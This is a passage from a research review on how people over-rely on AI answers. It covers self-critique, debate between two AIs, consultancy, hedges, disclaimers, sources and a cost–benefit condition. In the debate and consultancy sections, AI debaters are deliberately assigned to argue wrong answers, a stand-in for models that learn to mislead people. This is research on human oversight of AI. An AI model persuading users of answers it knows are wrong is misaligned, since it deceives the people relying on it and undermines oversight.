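People did better when they saw the search results and quotations without the reasoning or verdict. They were right 79.3% of the time when the checker's hidden verdict was right. When it was wrong, they were right 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5% without help, a difference that could be due to chance. The evidence the checker gathered was therefore useful, but showing its verdict was risky on cases that were hard for it.

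In a later round, when the pool of participants had more practice, the quotations no longer improved accuracy. The full display, with the checker's verdict and confidence, made people less accurate than they were without help (p = .004). Jain and colleagues conclude that the right kind of help depends on how skilled people already are.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) reports a similar problem. Participants checked AI-generated answers against documents. When a language model explained whether the document supported an answer, participants decided quickly but relied too much on the explanation and became less accurate. When they saw relevant passages from the document instead, they worked faster than with the whole document and did about as well.

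### What happens when a user challenges the model?

A user can also prompt a self-critique by telling the model that its answer seems wrong. A retraction is useful only if the model is more likely to retract a wrong answer than a right one. If a model is right 80% of the time, it must be four times as likely to retract a wrong answer as a right one for even half of its retractions to be justified. If it retracted every answer that was challenged, a retraction would give the user no information about whether the original answer was right.

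The experiments so far give only indirect evidence on whether models keep their correct answers. Wen and colleagues found that the larger Qwen model's accuracy on mathematics was 63% for its first answers, 62% after critiques and 64% after critiques of critiques. These averages may hide changes in both directions, because accuracy stays the same when a model abandons as many right answers as it corrects wrong ones. The smaller model's accuracy on English questions rose from 52% to 65%, so it corrected more answers than it lost.

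Forcing a model to change its answer can make the answer worse. Saunders and colleagues found that small models did exceptionally badly when they had to revise a summary in response to a critique and could not keep the original. Larger models improved their summaries, but revising without a critique often worked about as well.

Longer questioning isn't necessarily better either. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people had discussed factual questions with a language model. People averaged 4.5 turns in conversations that ended in a right answer and 5.6 in those that ended in a wrong one (p = .013), though this may be because harder questions led to longer conversations. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people often did well by answering the questions they knew and deferring to the model on the rest, which requires no skill at spotting its errors.

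Challenging an AI's answer is more likely to help if the challenge includes new information. In their review of earlier work, McAleese and colleagues note that models corrected themselves more successfully with outside information than by only reconsidering their own answers. Quoting a source that contradicts the answer gives the model something to check, while expressing doubt alone may only show the user how easily the model backs down.

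## Does a debate between two AIs help people find the right answer?

A user who challenges a model's answer relies on that model to judge its own work. In a debate, two AIs, often copies of the same model, defend opposite answers over several turns, and a human judge decides between them.

A debate lets each side reply to the other, unlike a fixed pair of arguments for and against an answer. When ChatGPT argued both sides of the claim about Joe Torre, it ranked him third in one argument and fifth in the other, citing Wikipedia both times. In a debate, the AI arguing for fifth place could have quoted the ranking and challenged its opponent to do the same.

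Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate between AIs in 2018. Their proposal assumes that a true claim is easier to defend under attack than a false one. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) express this assumption in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* as "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, a debater who makes a false claim risks being exposed, and the judge will usually side with the truth.

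Whether debate helps people find the right answer depends partly on what the judge already knows. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) includes part of a debate about American policy on supersonic airliners in the 1970s. One AI argued, correctly, that the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights and so held back an existing market, and it cited Concorde, which entered service in 1976. The other argued that the government had only funded research, and that nobody can ban something that doesn't functionally exist. A judge who has heard of Concorde can settle this at once, but one who hasn't will see one AI assert that the aircraft carried passengers and the other deny that such aircraft existed.

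*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes a way to measure how much debaters' replies to each other matter. In "double consultancy", the judge sees arguments for both answers, but neither side sees what the other wrote. If judges do better with a debate, the replies are probably the reason. None of the four debate experiments described below, all with human judges, included this comparison. They show the effect of using two opposing AIs instead of one, but can't separate the effect of the replies from that of seeing arguments for both answers.

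### Why researchers compare debate with consultancy

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI argues for an assigned answer and the judge may question it. They assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, which gives judges the same even odds as a debate between two answers, one right and one wrong. A judge who always believes the consultant will therefore be right only half the time.

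Michael and colleagues designed consultancy to represent a worst case of training on human approval, which can reward a model for merely sounding truthful. An AI told to argue for a wrong answer stands in for a model that has learned to mislead people. They acknowledge that a model trained in the ordinary way may be right more than half the time.

### Debates about a text the judge cannot see

In early work from 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues reported that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions.

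Michael and colleagues had more success with longer debates between people, most of them from New York University's debate team. The debaters could read a science-fiction story that the judge could not, and each defended one of two answers to a question about it. They could show the judge short extracts, which the software marked as genuine. The judge could end the debate after any round, and each extra round slightly lowered the judge's score.

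Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancy, and the debates were about a third shorter. In 46% of judges' mistakes in debates, the person defending the right answer had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate did no better than consultancy.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) did find an advantage for debate with AI debaters. The researchers used the same kind of stories and a newer model, GPT-4 Turbo, and picked the most persuasive of 16 drafts of each argument. Judges were right 88% of the time after debates, 78% after consultancy, and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. Judges were no more accurate when they could question the debaters.

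The 953 judgments in the final phase came from 21 people who were not typical users. They had weeks of practice, and the researchers had chosen them from a group of 30 for their agreement with one another and the quality of their explanations.

The judges could also trust the quotations, because software checked each one against the story. Without this check, an AI defending the wrong answer could invent a different story, and a judge who had never seen the real one could not tell. Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to debates with checked quotations. Some of the benefit probably came from the quotations themselves, since the judges knew nothing about the story beforehand.

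### Debates about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 judges with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 with sceptical views. GPT-4o argued over three rounds that a factual claim was true or false, and it could cite reference sources. Judges could ask questions in both debates and consultancy.

People with mainstream views could still get the answer wrong because the claims were quite specific. Someone who believes that masks work, for example, may not know whether cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones.

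Accuracy rose from 63.2% before the debates to 70.1% after them, and went from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Each procedure had 448 sessions.

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points whatever people believed beforehand, from 64.2% to 71.1% among mainstream judges and from 62.0% to 69.0% among sceptical ones. Consultancy lowered it from 63.4% to 55.9% among mainstream judges but raised it from 59.3% to 64.3% among sceptical ones. Debate therefore finished 15.2 points ahead of consultancy in the mainstream group (p < .01) and 4.7 points ahead in the sceptical group, a gap that could be due to chance. (The text gives p = .2 for the smaller gap. A caption gives p < .01, which doesn't fit the number of sessions.)

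Debate's advantage over consultancy did not differ significantly with people's prior beliefs (p = .13), so the results do not establish that debate suits people with mainstream views better.

### Debates between copies of a stronger model

Carro and colleagues report five experiments with 507 participants in all. The debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a much newer model from Anthropic, and they had no hidden text. The questions were about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and images of black holes. Each participant judged only one question.

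Participants first chose between a true and a false statement about the general topic, for example whether humans have built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. The researchers wanted about half of them to start with the false belief, so they could test both whether debate corrected people and whether it misled them. The split was already fairly even in most cases. Where it wasn't, a script removed people at random from the larger group. The final groups were close in size for debate (47 with the true belief and 45 with the false one) but less even for consultancy (48 and 32).

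Participants then chose between two statements that were more specific, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and chose again. Among the 92 people who read a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028 after correction for multiple tests). Among the 80 who questioned a consultant, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. In the debate group, accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4% among people who started with the false general belief and from 61.7% to 70.2% among the others, but neither rise was significant on its own.

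The overall gain of 16 points probably overstates the effect. The debate group happened to start below the 50% expected from guessing, and its final score of 53 out of 92 is not clearly better than guessing. Two other groups read debates of the same kind before discussing them. Accuracy rose by 11 points in one group (127 people) and 4 points in the other (105 people), but neither rise was significant. Across all three groups, accuracy rose by 10 points, from about 48% to 59%.

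The study's highest accuracy figures come from simulated votes. Carro and colleagues sorted 216 judgments they had already collected into 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate. The majority view was right in 43.1% of the groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. With weighted voting, in which more confident people count for more, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%, so weighting added only two correct groups after the debate.

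Weighting judges' answers by confidence can help because confident judges were more often right. Those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 after a debate were right 74.0% of the time, compared with 61.3% for all judges. Discussing a debate in small groups raised people's average confidence from 66 to 71, but their accuracy hardly changed (63.0% before and 62.2% after).

### Fewer people abandon a right answer

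The results of Rahman and colleagues and of Carro and colleagues also show how often people changed their minds in each direction. The percentages below are calculated from the published figures.

| Judges | Procedure | Wrong at first, then right | Right at first, then wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, mainstream views | Debate | 43% | 13% |
| | Consultancy | 42% | 36% |
| Rahman and colleagues, sceptical views | Debate | 46% | 17% |
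| | Consultancy | 49% | 25% |
| Carro and colleagues, everyone | Debate | 35% | 11% |
| | Consultancy | 41% | 44% |

Judges corrected about as many of their mistakes with debate as with consultancy, where a single AI argues for an answer, but fewer of them were talked out of right answers with debate. This is probably because only the judge can oppose a consultant who argues for the wrong answer, whereas in a debate another AI defends the judge's right answer.

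In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, consultancy also raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 without improving their accuracy. After debate, confidence rose less, from 58 to 68.

### Is a debate better than accepting the assistant's answer?

A consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time by design, whereas the assistants people use every day are usually right. Therefore, even if people judge more accurately with debate than with consultancy, this does not show that debate is better than simply accepting the assistant's answer.

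The COVID-19 experiment allows a rough comparison of consultancy and debate. Judges accepted the consultant's answer in 84% of the sessions in which it was right and 63% of those in which it was wrong. We can get comparable figures for debate by treating one of the two debaters, picked at random, as the assistant. Judges sided with the right debater 70% of the time, so they would accept this assistant's answer about 70% of the time when it was right and 30% when it was wrong. These figures give a $d'$ of about 0.67 for consultancy and 1.05 for debate. By this estimate, debate improved discrimination and roughly halved overreliance, but judges also accepted fewer correct answers.

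With an assistant that is usually right, the loss on correct answers matters more. Suppose the assistant is right with probability $p$, and people respond to its right and wrong arguments as they did to the consultant's. Their accuracy after questioning it would then be

$$0.84\,p + 0.37\,(1-p).$$

The table compares this with accepting every answer and with reading a debate, assuming that accuracy after a debate stays at 70%.

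| Assistant is right | Accept every answer | Question the assistant | Read a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 50% | 61% | 70% |
| 70% of the time | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 90% of the time | 90% | 79% | 70% |

Debate has a clear advantage over consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer, when that AI argues for the right answer 50% of the time, the rate researchers use. The advantage disappears at about 70%, and above that people would do better to accept every answer the AI gives. This estimate may understate the benefit of debate, because a more accurate model might also argue better for the right answer.

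The other experiments with AI debaters raise the same doubt. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, a language model that could read the whole story answered 92.5% of similar questions correctly, compared with 88% for people who judged debates. Carro and colleagues do not report how often Claude Opus 4.5 would have been right on its own. But Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model they tested as a judge, chose the right statement about 85% of the time before it read any debate. People who simply accepted that model's answers would have scored far higher than the 57.6% that people reached after debates.

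That comparison does not refute the original case for debate, which concerns AI systems that people cannot trust to report their information honestly. Accepting every answer from such a system offers no protection. But when an assistant makes an everyday mistake, it often has no better answer to give. In the story experiments, the AI defending the right answer could look up the evidence for it. If a model's wrong answer is the best it can produce, a copy assigned to defend the right answer may be unable to explain why that answer is right and may argue for it badly.

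Recchia and colleagues tested two-sided arguments under conditions closer to everyday use, because they let the model give its own answer and told people that the model was usually right. People who only talked to the model were right significantly less often than they would have been by accepting its original answers (p = .003). Those who first read its arguments for both answers did about as well as the model alone. The chance of a bonus for questioning the model well made no significant difference. The two arguments did not include replies to each other, so the study does not show whether people who read a full debate would have done better than the model alone.

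## Does it help to show uncertainty, inconsistencies and sources?

Adding a warning or a source link to a single answer takes much less effort than a debate, which needs two AIs and a judge who will read both sides. In most experiments, these additions make people accept somewhat fewer wrong answers. Whether people also get better at telling wrong answers from correct ones depends largely on whether they check the answer and what they can check it against.

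Suppose someone asks whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. The right answer is no, because only about half do. An AI that wrongly answers yes could present its answer in any of these formats.

| Format | What the person sees |
|---|---|
| Verbal hedge | "I'm not sure, but I'd guess that more than two-thirds do." |
| Numerical confidence | "Yes, more than two-thirds do. Confidence: 60%." |
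| Highlighted uncertain words | "Yes, more than **two-thirds** do." |
| General disclaimer | "Yes, more than two-thirds do. AI can make mistakes, so check important facts." |
| Visible inconsistency | "Yes, more than two-thirds do. Brazil has 213 million people and South America has 430 million." |
| Source link | "Yes, more than two-thirds do. Source: CIA World Factbook, Brazil." |

The hedge, the percentage and the highlighting all indicate doubt about this particular answer. The disclaimer appears with every answer, so it can't show which ones are doubtful. The inconsistency lets a reader find the mistake from the answer alone, since 213 is about half of 430. The link lets a reader look up the figures. Nobody adds an inconsistency on purpose, but software could search for contradictions in an answer and highlight them.

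### Where does a confidence figure come from?

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. If the whole answer is "yes" or a single letter, the probability of that token can serve as the confidence figure. For a longer answer, software can combine the probabilities of all the tokens or highlight words with low probabilities. Another method is to ask the model to state its confidence, which it also generates as text.

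Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, point out that a model's probability of writing a text may not be what users mean by uncertainty, since users want to know how likely the answer is to be true. A model might give "about 213 million" and "roughly 213 million" a probability of 50% each, although both state the same fact. It might also give a very high probability to a mistake that many websites repeat. The paper cites research showing that models are often overconfident, and that phrases such as "obviously" or "I'm not sure" are a poor guide to whether their answers are correct.

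A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. But good calibration alone doesn't help readers find the mistakes. An AI that is right 75% of the time could show "75%" beside every answer and be perfectly calibrated, without indicating which answers are more likely to be wrong.

Now suppose that the same AI gives 90% confidence to some answers and 40% to others.

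| Confidence shown | Answers | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70 | 63 | 7 |
| 40% | 30 | 12 | 18 |

This AI is also perfectly calibrated and right 75% of the time, but its average confidence is 82% for right answers and 54% for wrong ones. A reader with time to check 30 answers could find 18 of the 25 mistakes by checking the ones with the lowest confidence, compared with seven or eight by checking at random.

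A confidence score can be useful even when it is badly calibrated, as long as it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones and the reader knows how to interpret it. If a model showed 99% for every right answer and 90% for every wrong one, the 90% would be far too high, but a reader who learned that it signaled a wrong answer could catch every mistake.

Many people find that second step hard. According to Kim and colleagues, even experts often misread numerical and graphical displays of uncertainty, and most people find words more intuitive, though words are less precise. The evidence on numbers is mixed. Kim and colleagues cite experiments by Bansal and colleagues as showing that seeing an AI's numerical confidence improved people's performance. But in the LSAT experiment by Cohen and colleagues, students who saw ChatGPT-5's stated probabilities did no better than those who saw only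 its answers. In the study by Xu and colleagues, showing GPT-5-mini's confidence could not have helped on the questions about deceptive assistants, because it was no higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

A model's explanation may sound equally sure of every answer, hiding useful information in the model's internal probabilities. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of how people notice and handle AI errors, cites research that adjusted explanations to match the model's internal confidence. This narrowed the gap between users' confidence and the model's accuracy.

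### Hedges in words

Kim and colleagues tested verbal hedges with 404 people recruited online in the United States. Each person answered eight yes-or-no medical questions that most people would not know the answer to, and could open links or search the web. Three groups also saw an answer to each question from a fictional AI search engine. These answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023, and the researchers picked questions so that four answers were right and four were wrong.

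For one group, half of the AI's answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like". For another, half began with an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". A third group saw the AI's answers without hedges, and a fourth worked without AI.

First-person hedges significantly lowered people's agreement with the AI, from 80.9% to 74.8%, and significantly raised their accuracy, from 63.9% to 72.8%. With impersonal hedges, agreement was 77.6% and accuracy was 67.9%, neither significantly different from the figures without hedges. People without AI were most accurate, at 74.2%, because the AI was wrong half the time.

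The paper concludes that the first-person wording works better, but the evidence for that is weak. The two hedged groups did not differ significantly from each other in agreement or accuracy. The clearest difference was that people wanted to use the system less with first-person hedges (an average of 2.91 out of 5) than with impersonal ones (3.36).

Kim and colleagues also analyzed correct and wrong answers separately, which they described as exploratory. The acceptance rates below are estimates from their statistical models, and $d'$ and $c$ come from the usual formulas.

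| AI's answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group that saw no hedges | 88.5% | 67.0% | 0.76 | −0.82 |
| First-person group, answer without a hedge | 92.2% | 56.4% | 1.26 | −0.79 |
| First-person group, answer with a hedge | 89.2% | 48.0% | 1.29 | −0.59 |
| Impersonal group, answer without a hedge | 94.8% | 67.2% | 1.18 | −1.04 |
| Impersonal group, answer with a hedge | 83.1% | 52.0% | 0.91 | −0.50 |

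Hedging reduced overreliance, but much of it remained. People still accepted about half of the AI's hedged wrong answers, while people without AI gave the same wrong answers 35.3% of the time.

The researchers placed the hedges at random, so readers could not use them to identify which answers were wrong. Accordingly, within each group, readers were more likely to reject an answer when it was hedged, but they were not clearly better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

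Yet the first-person group as a whole seems to have been better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the group that saw no hedges. The most likely reason is that people checked answers. Those in the first-person group said they had searched the web for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others, a significant difference. In *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, Sohn, Hong and Park saw a similar tendency in a pilot with only six people. First-person hedging, unlike impersonal hedging, also seems to have made people warier of the answers without a hedge.

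Hedges should work better if the AI uses them mainly when it is wrong. Suppose it hedged 70% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones, and people responded to each answer as the impersonal group did. They would accept 92% of the right answers and 57% of the wrong ones, compared with 89% and 60% when the hedges are random. Both rates improve only slightly, because people accept so many wrong answers with or without a hedge.

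A hedge can also fail because people misread its purpose. Of the 186 people who had seen hedges, 102 said the AI had expressed uncertainty because it was unable to answer that particular question. A few thought it was trying to seem more human or to avoid liability, which gives a person little reason to check the answer.

### Disclaimers, highlighting and implied answers

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared ordinary advice from GPT-4o with three other displays. The 400 participants answered two difficult LSAT questions and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two glass jars from photographs. They answered each question first without advice, then again after seeing it. The researchers showed good and bad advice about equally often.

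Each of four groups saw a different display:

- **Ordinary advice.** GPT-4o recommended an answer and explained it.
- **Disclaimer.** The same advice ended with a note that began "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem".
- **Highlighting.** The same advice had its uncertain words marked in pink or red. Red marked tokens with a log probability below −1, which is a probability of about 37% or less, and pink marked those up to about 61%.
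- **Implied answer.** For the LSAT questions, GPT-4o argued for an option without stating it. For the jars, the researchers removed the last step of the calculation, so participants had to do the sum themselves to learn the AI's estimate.

The table covers only cases in which a person's first answer differed from the advice. For the jar estimates, advice counts as good if following it would have improved the person's own estimate, and a person counts as following it if they moved more than halfway towards the AI's figure.

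| Display | LSAT overreliance | LSAT underreliance | Jar overreliance | Jar underreliance | Time spent on the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 56% | 34% | 61% | 20% | – |
| Disclaimer | 44% | 29% | 53% | 26% | About the same |
| Highlighting | 38% | 48% | 58% | 20% | Longer |
| Implied answer | 37% | 42% | 45% | 55% | Longest |

Bo and colleagues measured how long each person spent on the advice relative to how long they had spent on their first answer. By this measure, people spent nearly twice as long on the implied answers as on ordinary advice about the jars.

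On the LSAT questions, the disclaimer was the only display that lowered both overreliance and underreliance. Calculated with the usual formulas, $d'$, which measures how well people tell good advice from bad, rises from 0.26 with ordinary advice to 0.70 with the disclaimer. Their general tendency to accept or reject advice, $c$, hardly changes. Highlighting and implied answers reduced overreliance more, but people also rejected more of the good advice. They became more inclined to reject any advice, good or bad, and improved less at telling the two apart, with a $d'$ of 0.36 for highlighting and 0.53 for implied answers.

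Surprisingly, a fixed sentence did better than highlighting the specific words that were uncertain. The sentence may have prompted people to reread the question, which contained everything they needed to answer it, while the highlighting may have drawn attention to places where the model could have chosen a different word. Bo and colleagues did not tell participants how the highlighting worked. People who saw it also rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful than people who saw ordinary advice did.

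However, the result for the disclaimer is fragile. It rests on two LSAT questions and about 175 decisions per group. The drop in overreliance was borderline (p = .05), and the drop in underreliance could easily be chance (p = .2). The ratio of good advice followed to bad advice followed improved significantly (p = .04), but the researchers tested this ratio for all three displays on both tasks, and one significant result among those tests could arise by chance. On the jar task, the disclaimer left $d'$ unchanged at about 0.57.

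Implied answers did worst on the jars. People followed 45% of the good advice and 45% of the bad advice, so they showed no ability to tell the two apart. Many may have skipped the sum and kept their own estimate, as the effort account of Vasconcelos and colleagues would predict. When Bo and colleagues counted any movement towards the AI's figure as following it, implied answers cut overreliance from 85% to 57% but raised underreliance from 9% to 33%. (Both changes were significant. For the larger rise in the table, from 20% to 55%, the paper gives p = .17, which is probably a misprint.)

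The displays also did little to make people doubt their mistakes. On the LSAT questions, confidence rose more after people wrongly followed or ignored the advice than after they made the right choice (p = .02). People gained less confidence from following bad advice than good advice only when they saw the disclaimer.

All of this happened after people had committed to their own answer. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that answering first is itself a form of cognitive forcing, so the disclaimer might help people less if they see the AI's answer first. They also expect a fixed disclaimer to lose its effect as people get used to it.

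Other research on general warnings is less encouraging. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which medical students made diagnoses with advice from ChatGPT. The standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how the students used the advice. Blanchard and colleagues also reviewed a study in which an intervention made people more sceptical of AI in general but no less influenced by the particular falsehoods they read.

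Warnings that describe where an AI tends to fail look more promising. Blanchard and colleagues cite a study of three kinds of task in which such descriptions helped people find the AI's errors and rely on it more appropriately. For example, readers warned that an AI often miscounts objects in photographs know which answers to check, but they can't learn this from a general warning that it can make mistakes.

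### Sources and visible inconsistencies

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), some of whom had earlier studied hedges, tested the effect of sources in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They asked 308 people eight factual questions each and showed them answers from a fictional language model called Theta, half of which were wrong. Each answer came alone, with an explanation, with three links to sources, or with both. Each person saw every combination twice, once with a correct answer and once with a wrong one.

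| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

A negative $d'$ means that people accepted wrong answers more often than correct ones. The researchers caused this by choosing questions that most people in a pilot got wrong, so Theta's wrong answers tended to match what participants already believed.

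Explanations made people accept more correct answers and more wrong ones, as in several earlier experiments. Sources made them accept more correct answers and fewer wrong ones, which few interventions do. The effect of sources differed significantly between correct and wrong answers (p = .002).

Most AI assistants explain their answers by default, so the most practical comparison is between an explanation alone and an explanation with sources. Adding sources lowered overreliance from 82.8% to 76.9% and raised acceptance of correct answers by about two percentage points. Sources worked better without an explanation, perhaps because an explanation makes an answer feel complete. Blanchard and colleagues suggest something similar, and add that sources make an answer easier to verify. But people rated answers with both an explanation and sources as better justified and more useful than answers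 with sources alone, so a company that followed its users' ratings would add the explanation.

The experiment also produced some visible inconsistencies by accident. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted the answer. One was the explanation about Brazil. Another said skin contains a higher percentage of water than the lungs, then gave figures of 64% for skin and 83% for the lungs.

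People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers when the explanation was inconsistent, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent (p = .002). With no explanation, they accepted about 73%, so an inconsistency roughly offset the increase caused by adding an explanation. People still accepted most of the wrong answers that the explanation contradicted, although they could have seen the problem by comparing the figures.

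This comparison is weaker than the one for sources, because the researchers did not assign the inconsistencies at random. The inconsistencies occurred in only three questions, which may have differed from the rest in other ways. None of the explanations for correct answers contained an inconsistency, so the experiment does not show how often one would lead people to reject a correct answer.

Inconsistencies can also appear between answers. In an earlier study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people talked through their reasoning while they answered questions with ChatGPT. After ChatGPT gave two different years for the launch of Tesla's first car, one participant asked about each fact separately and reached the right answer. Users can check for such inconsistencies by asking the same question again in a new conversation, but a model that repeats its mistake will seem more reliable than it is.

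### Do people open the sources?

In the experiment with Theta, people opened at least one link in only 26% of the cases where links were available. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened any, and 45 opened links for all four answers that had them.

| Wrong answers | Accepted |
|---|---|
| No sources shown | 80.5% |
| Sources shown, none opened | 75.8% |
| Sources shown, at least one opened | 63.0% |

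By simple arithmetic, a little over half of the fall in overreliance came from the quarter of cases in which people opened a link. This estimate is rough because people who open links may be more careful anyway, or may open them when they already doubt the answer. People who opened a link still accepted nearly two-thirds of the wrong answers, and they spent about twice as long on each question as people who didn't (2.11 minutes compared with 1.08).

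Many people seem to have treated the links as proof. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, adding sources raised people's confidence in their final answer from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7, and their rating of how well Theta had justified its answer from 2.81 to 3.90. Some participants wrote that links made an answer more credible, and 29 said they had rejected answers because they had no links. Rejecting answers without links makes sense only if wrong answers are less likely to have them, which wasn't the case in this experiment.

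People who don't open a link may still read its title. In the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues, one participant assumed the AI was right whenever a link's title gave the same answer. Participants said they had relied on their own reading of the linked sources for 64% to 72% of the questions, depending on the group, but they had clicked on a link for only 31% to 35%. Researchers who only asked people whether they checked the sources would therefore greatly overestimate how often people check them.

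The sources in the Theta experiment were all real and relevant, and generally accurate. Kim and colleagues warn that bad sources could do harm by making an answer look more trustworthy. Sohn and colleagues cite research showing that citations raised trust even when they were irrelevant, and that about a quarter of ChatGPT's citations failed to support its answers. If readers take the presence of a link as proof, it will persuade them about as well even when it leads to the wrong page.

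### Tying each claim to its evidence

Readers given a link to a long document still have to find the relevant passage. Earlier work suggests that showing the passage itself helps. In the experiments by Jain and colleagues, people judged sentences more accurately at first when they saw quotations without the AI's verdict. Some newer systems match each claim in an answer to a specific piece of evidence.

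Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026), in *PaperTrail*, built such a system for questions about scientific papers. A language model first extracts the claims and evidence from each paper. When the user asks a question, the system splits the AI's answer into separate claims and matches them with the claims in the papers. It then shows the user which statements have support, which have none, and which claims in the papers the answer left out.

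A list of omitted claims could help with explanations that mislead by omission, like some of those that Ajwani and colleagues studied. Readers who followed a link beside each statement in such an explanation would only confirm that the statement was true, whereas the list might include the claim that changes the conclusion.

The researchers tested PaperTrail with 26 scientists and engineers at NASA. Each edited two short AI-written texts about four papers on exploring Mars. They used PaperTrail for one text and a simpler display for the other. In the simpler display, clicking on a sentence in the AI's answer brought up the matching passage from a paper. The comparison shows what matching individual claims adds to ordinary citations.

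Average trust in the AI was 3.68 out of 7 with PaperTrail and 4.22 with the simpler display (p = .015). But people did not edit the AI's text any more. Martin-Boyle and colleagues measured reliance by how much of the draft survived:

$$\text{reliance} = 1 - \frac{\text{words added, deleted or replaced}}{\text{words in the longer of the two texts}}.$$

On a scale where 1 means the person changed nothing, the average score was 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers think participants became more cautious but kept most of the text because editing was hard work and time was short. Participants liked the idea of seeing the claims separately but found the screen cluttered.

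The measure has little to do with overreliance in the sense of how many wrong answers people accept. Someone who corrected the only false figure in a 150-word text would score 0.99, which looks like almost complete reliance, while someone who kept the false figure but rewrote the text in their own style would score much lower. Lower trust did not lead to more editing in the experiment, but the experiment can't show whether people removed more of the mistakes.

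Such a display can also be wrong. The software found 88% of the claims that people had marked in 50 biomedical abstracts. It found 62% on another set, where a language model had listed the claims, though errors in that list may explain some of the shortfall. If the software misses a claim in a paper, it may label a well-supported statement as unsupported.

### What about confident errors?

The obvious objection to showing uncertainty is that it doesn't flag the most dangerous mistakes, which are those the model makes with confidence. These wrong answers come with a high percentage and no hedges or highlighted words. Even perfect calibration doesn't remove the problem. In the example of the perfectly calibrated AI that gave 90% confidence to 70 of its answers, seven of those answers were wrong.

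The medical experiment gives little sign that hedging some answers makes the others look safe. People who had seen impersonal hedges accepted 67.2% of the wrong answers without hedges, and those who had seen first-person hedges accepted 56.4%, compared with 67.0% in the group that saw no hedges at all. But the hedges were placed at random, and each person saw only eight answers. If an AI hedged mainly when it was wrong, regular users might well learn to trust its unhedged answers and be less alert to mistakes in them.

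Sources can expose a mistake however confident the model is. The experiment with Theta in effect tested this, because Theta stated every wrong answer without hedging. To get sources for the wrong answers, the researchers asked the search engine Perplexity why each one was correct, and the pages it found still tended to contain accurate information. A reader who opened them had a fair chance of discovering the mistake. Sources don't help if they repeat the model's error, and they help much less if nobody opens them.

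Inconsistencies are less reliable as a defence. The researchers asked ChatGPT to defend wrong answers they had chosen, and in some cases it gave correct figures that contradicted the answer. When a model makes a confident mistake of its own, its figures may be wrong too. An AI that put South America's population at 300 million would have written a consistent explanation for its answer about Brazil, because 213 million is 71% of 300 million. A reader would have to look up the population to catch the error.

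Designers can at least stop a model from expressing confidence that it has no basis for. Kim and colleagues cite research in which first-person expressions of confidence made overreliance worse, and they advise caution in using them. Descriptions of where a model tends to fail can also help, because they are based on its record on similar questions and apply even when it sounds sure. But someone has to test the model on such questions first.

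## When does an intervention cost more than it saves?

Whether an intervention does more good than harm depends largely on the AI's error rate. Most interventions that make people reject more wrong answers also make them reject more correct ones, and an accurate AI gives far more correct answers than wrong ones. Testing the AI on the kinds of questions its users ask reveals its error rate.

### The break-even condition

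Let $p$ be the AI's accuracy, and suppose an intervention lowers acceptance of wrong answers by $x$ percentage points and acceptance of correct answers by $y$ points. Per 100 answers, people then avoid accepting $(1-p)x$ wrong answers but reject $py$ correct ones that they would otherwise have accepted. If both mistakes cost the same, and rejecting a wrong answer leaves only the right one, the intervention gains only if

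$$(1-p)\,x > p\,y, \quad\text{which means}\quad p < \frac{x}{x+y}.$$

Take an intervention that lowers acceptance of wrong answers by 20 points and of correct answers by 5.

| AI accuracy | Wrong answers no longer accepted, per 100 | Correct answers newly rejected, per 100 | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 2.5 | +7.5 |
| 80% | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 95% | 1 | 4.75 | −3.75 |

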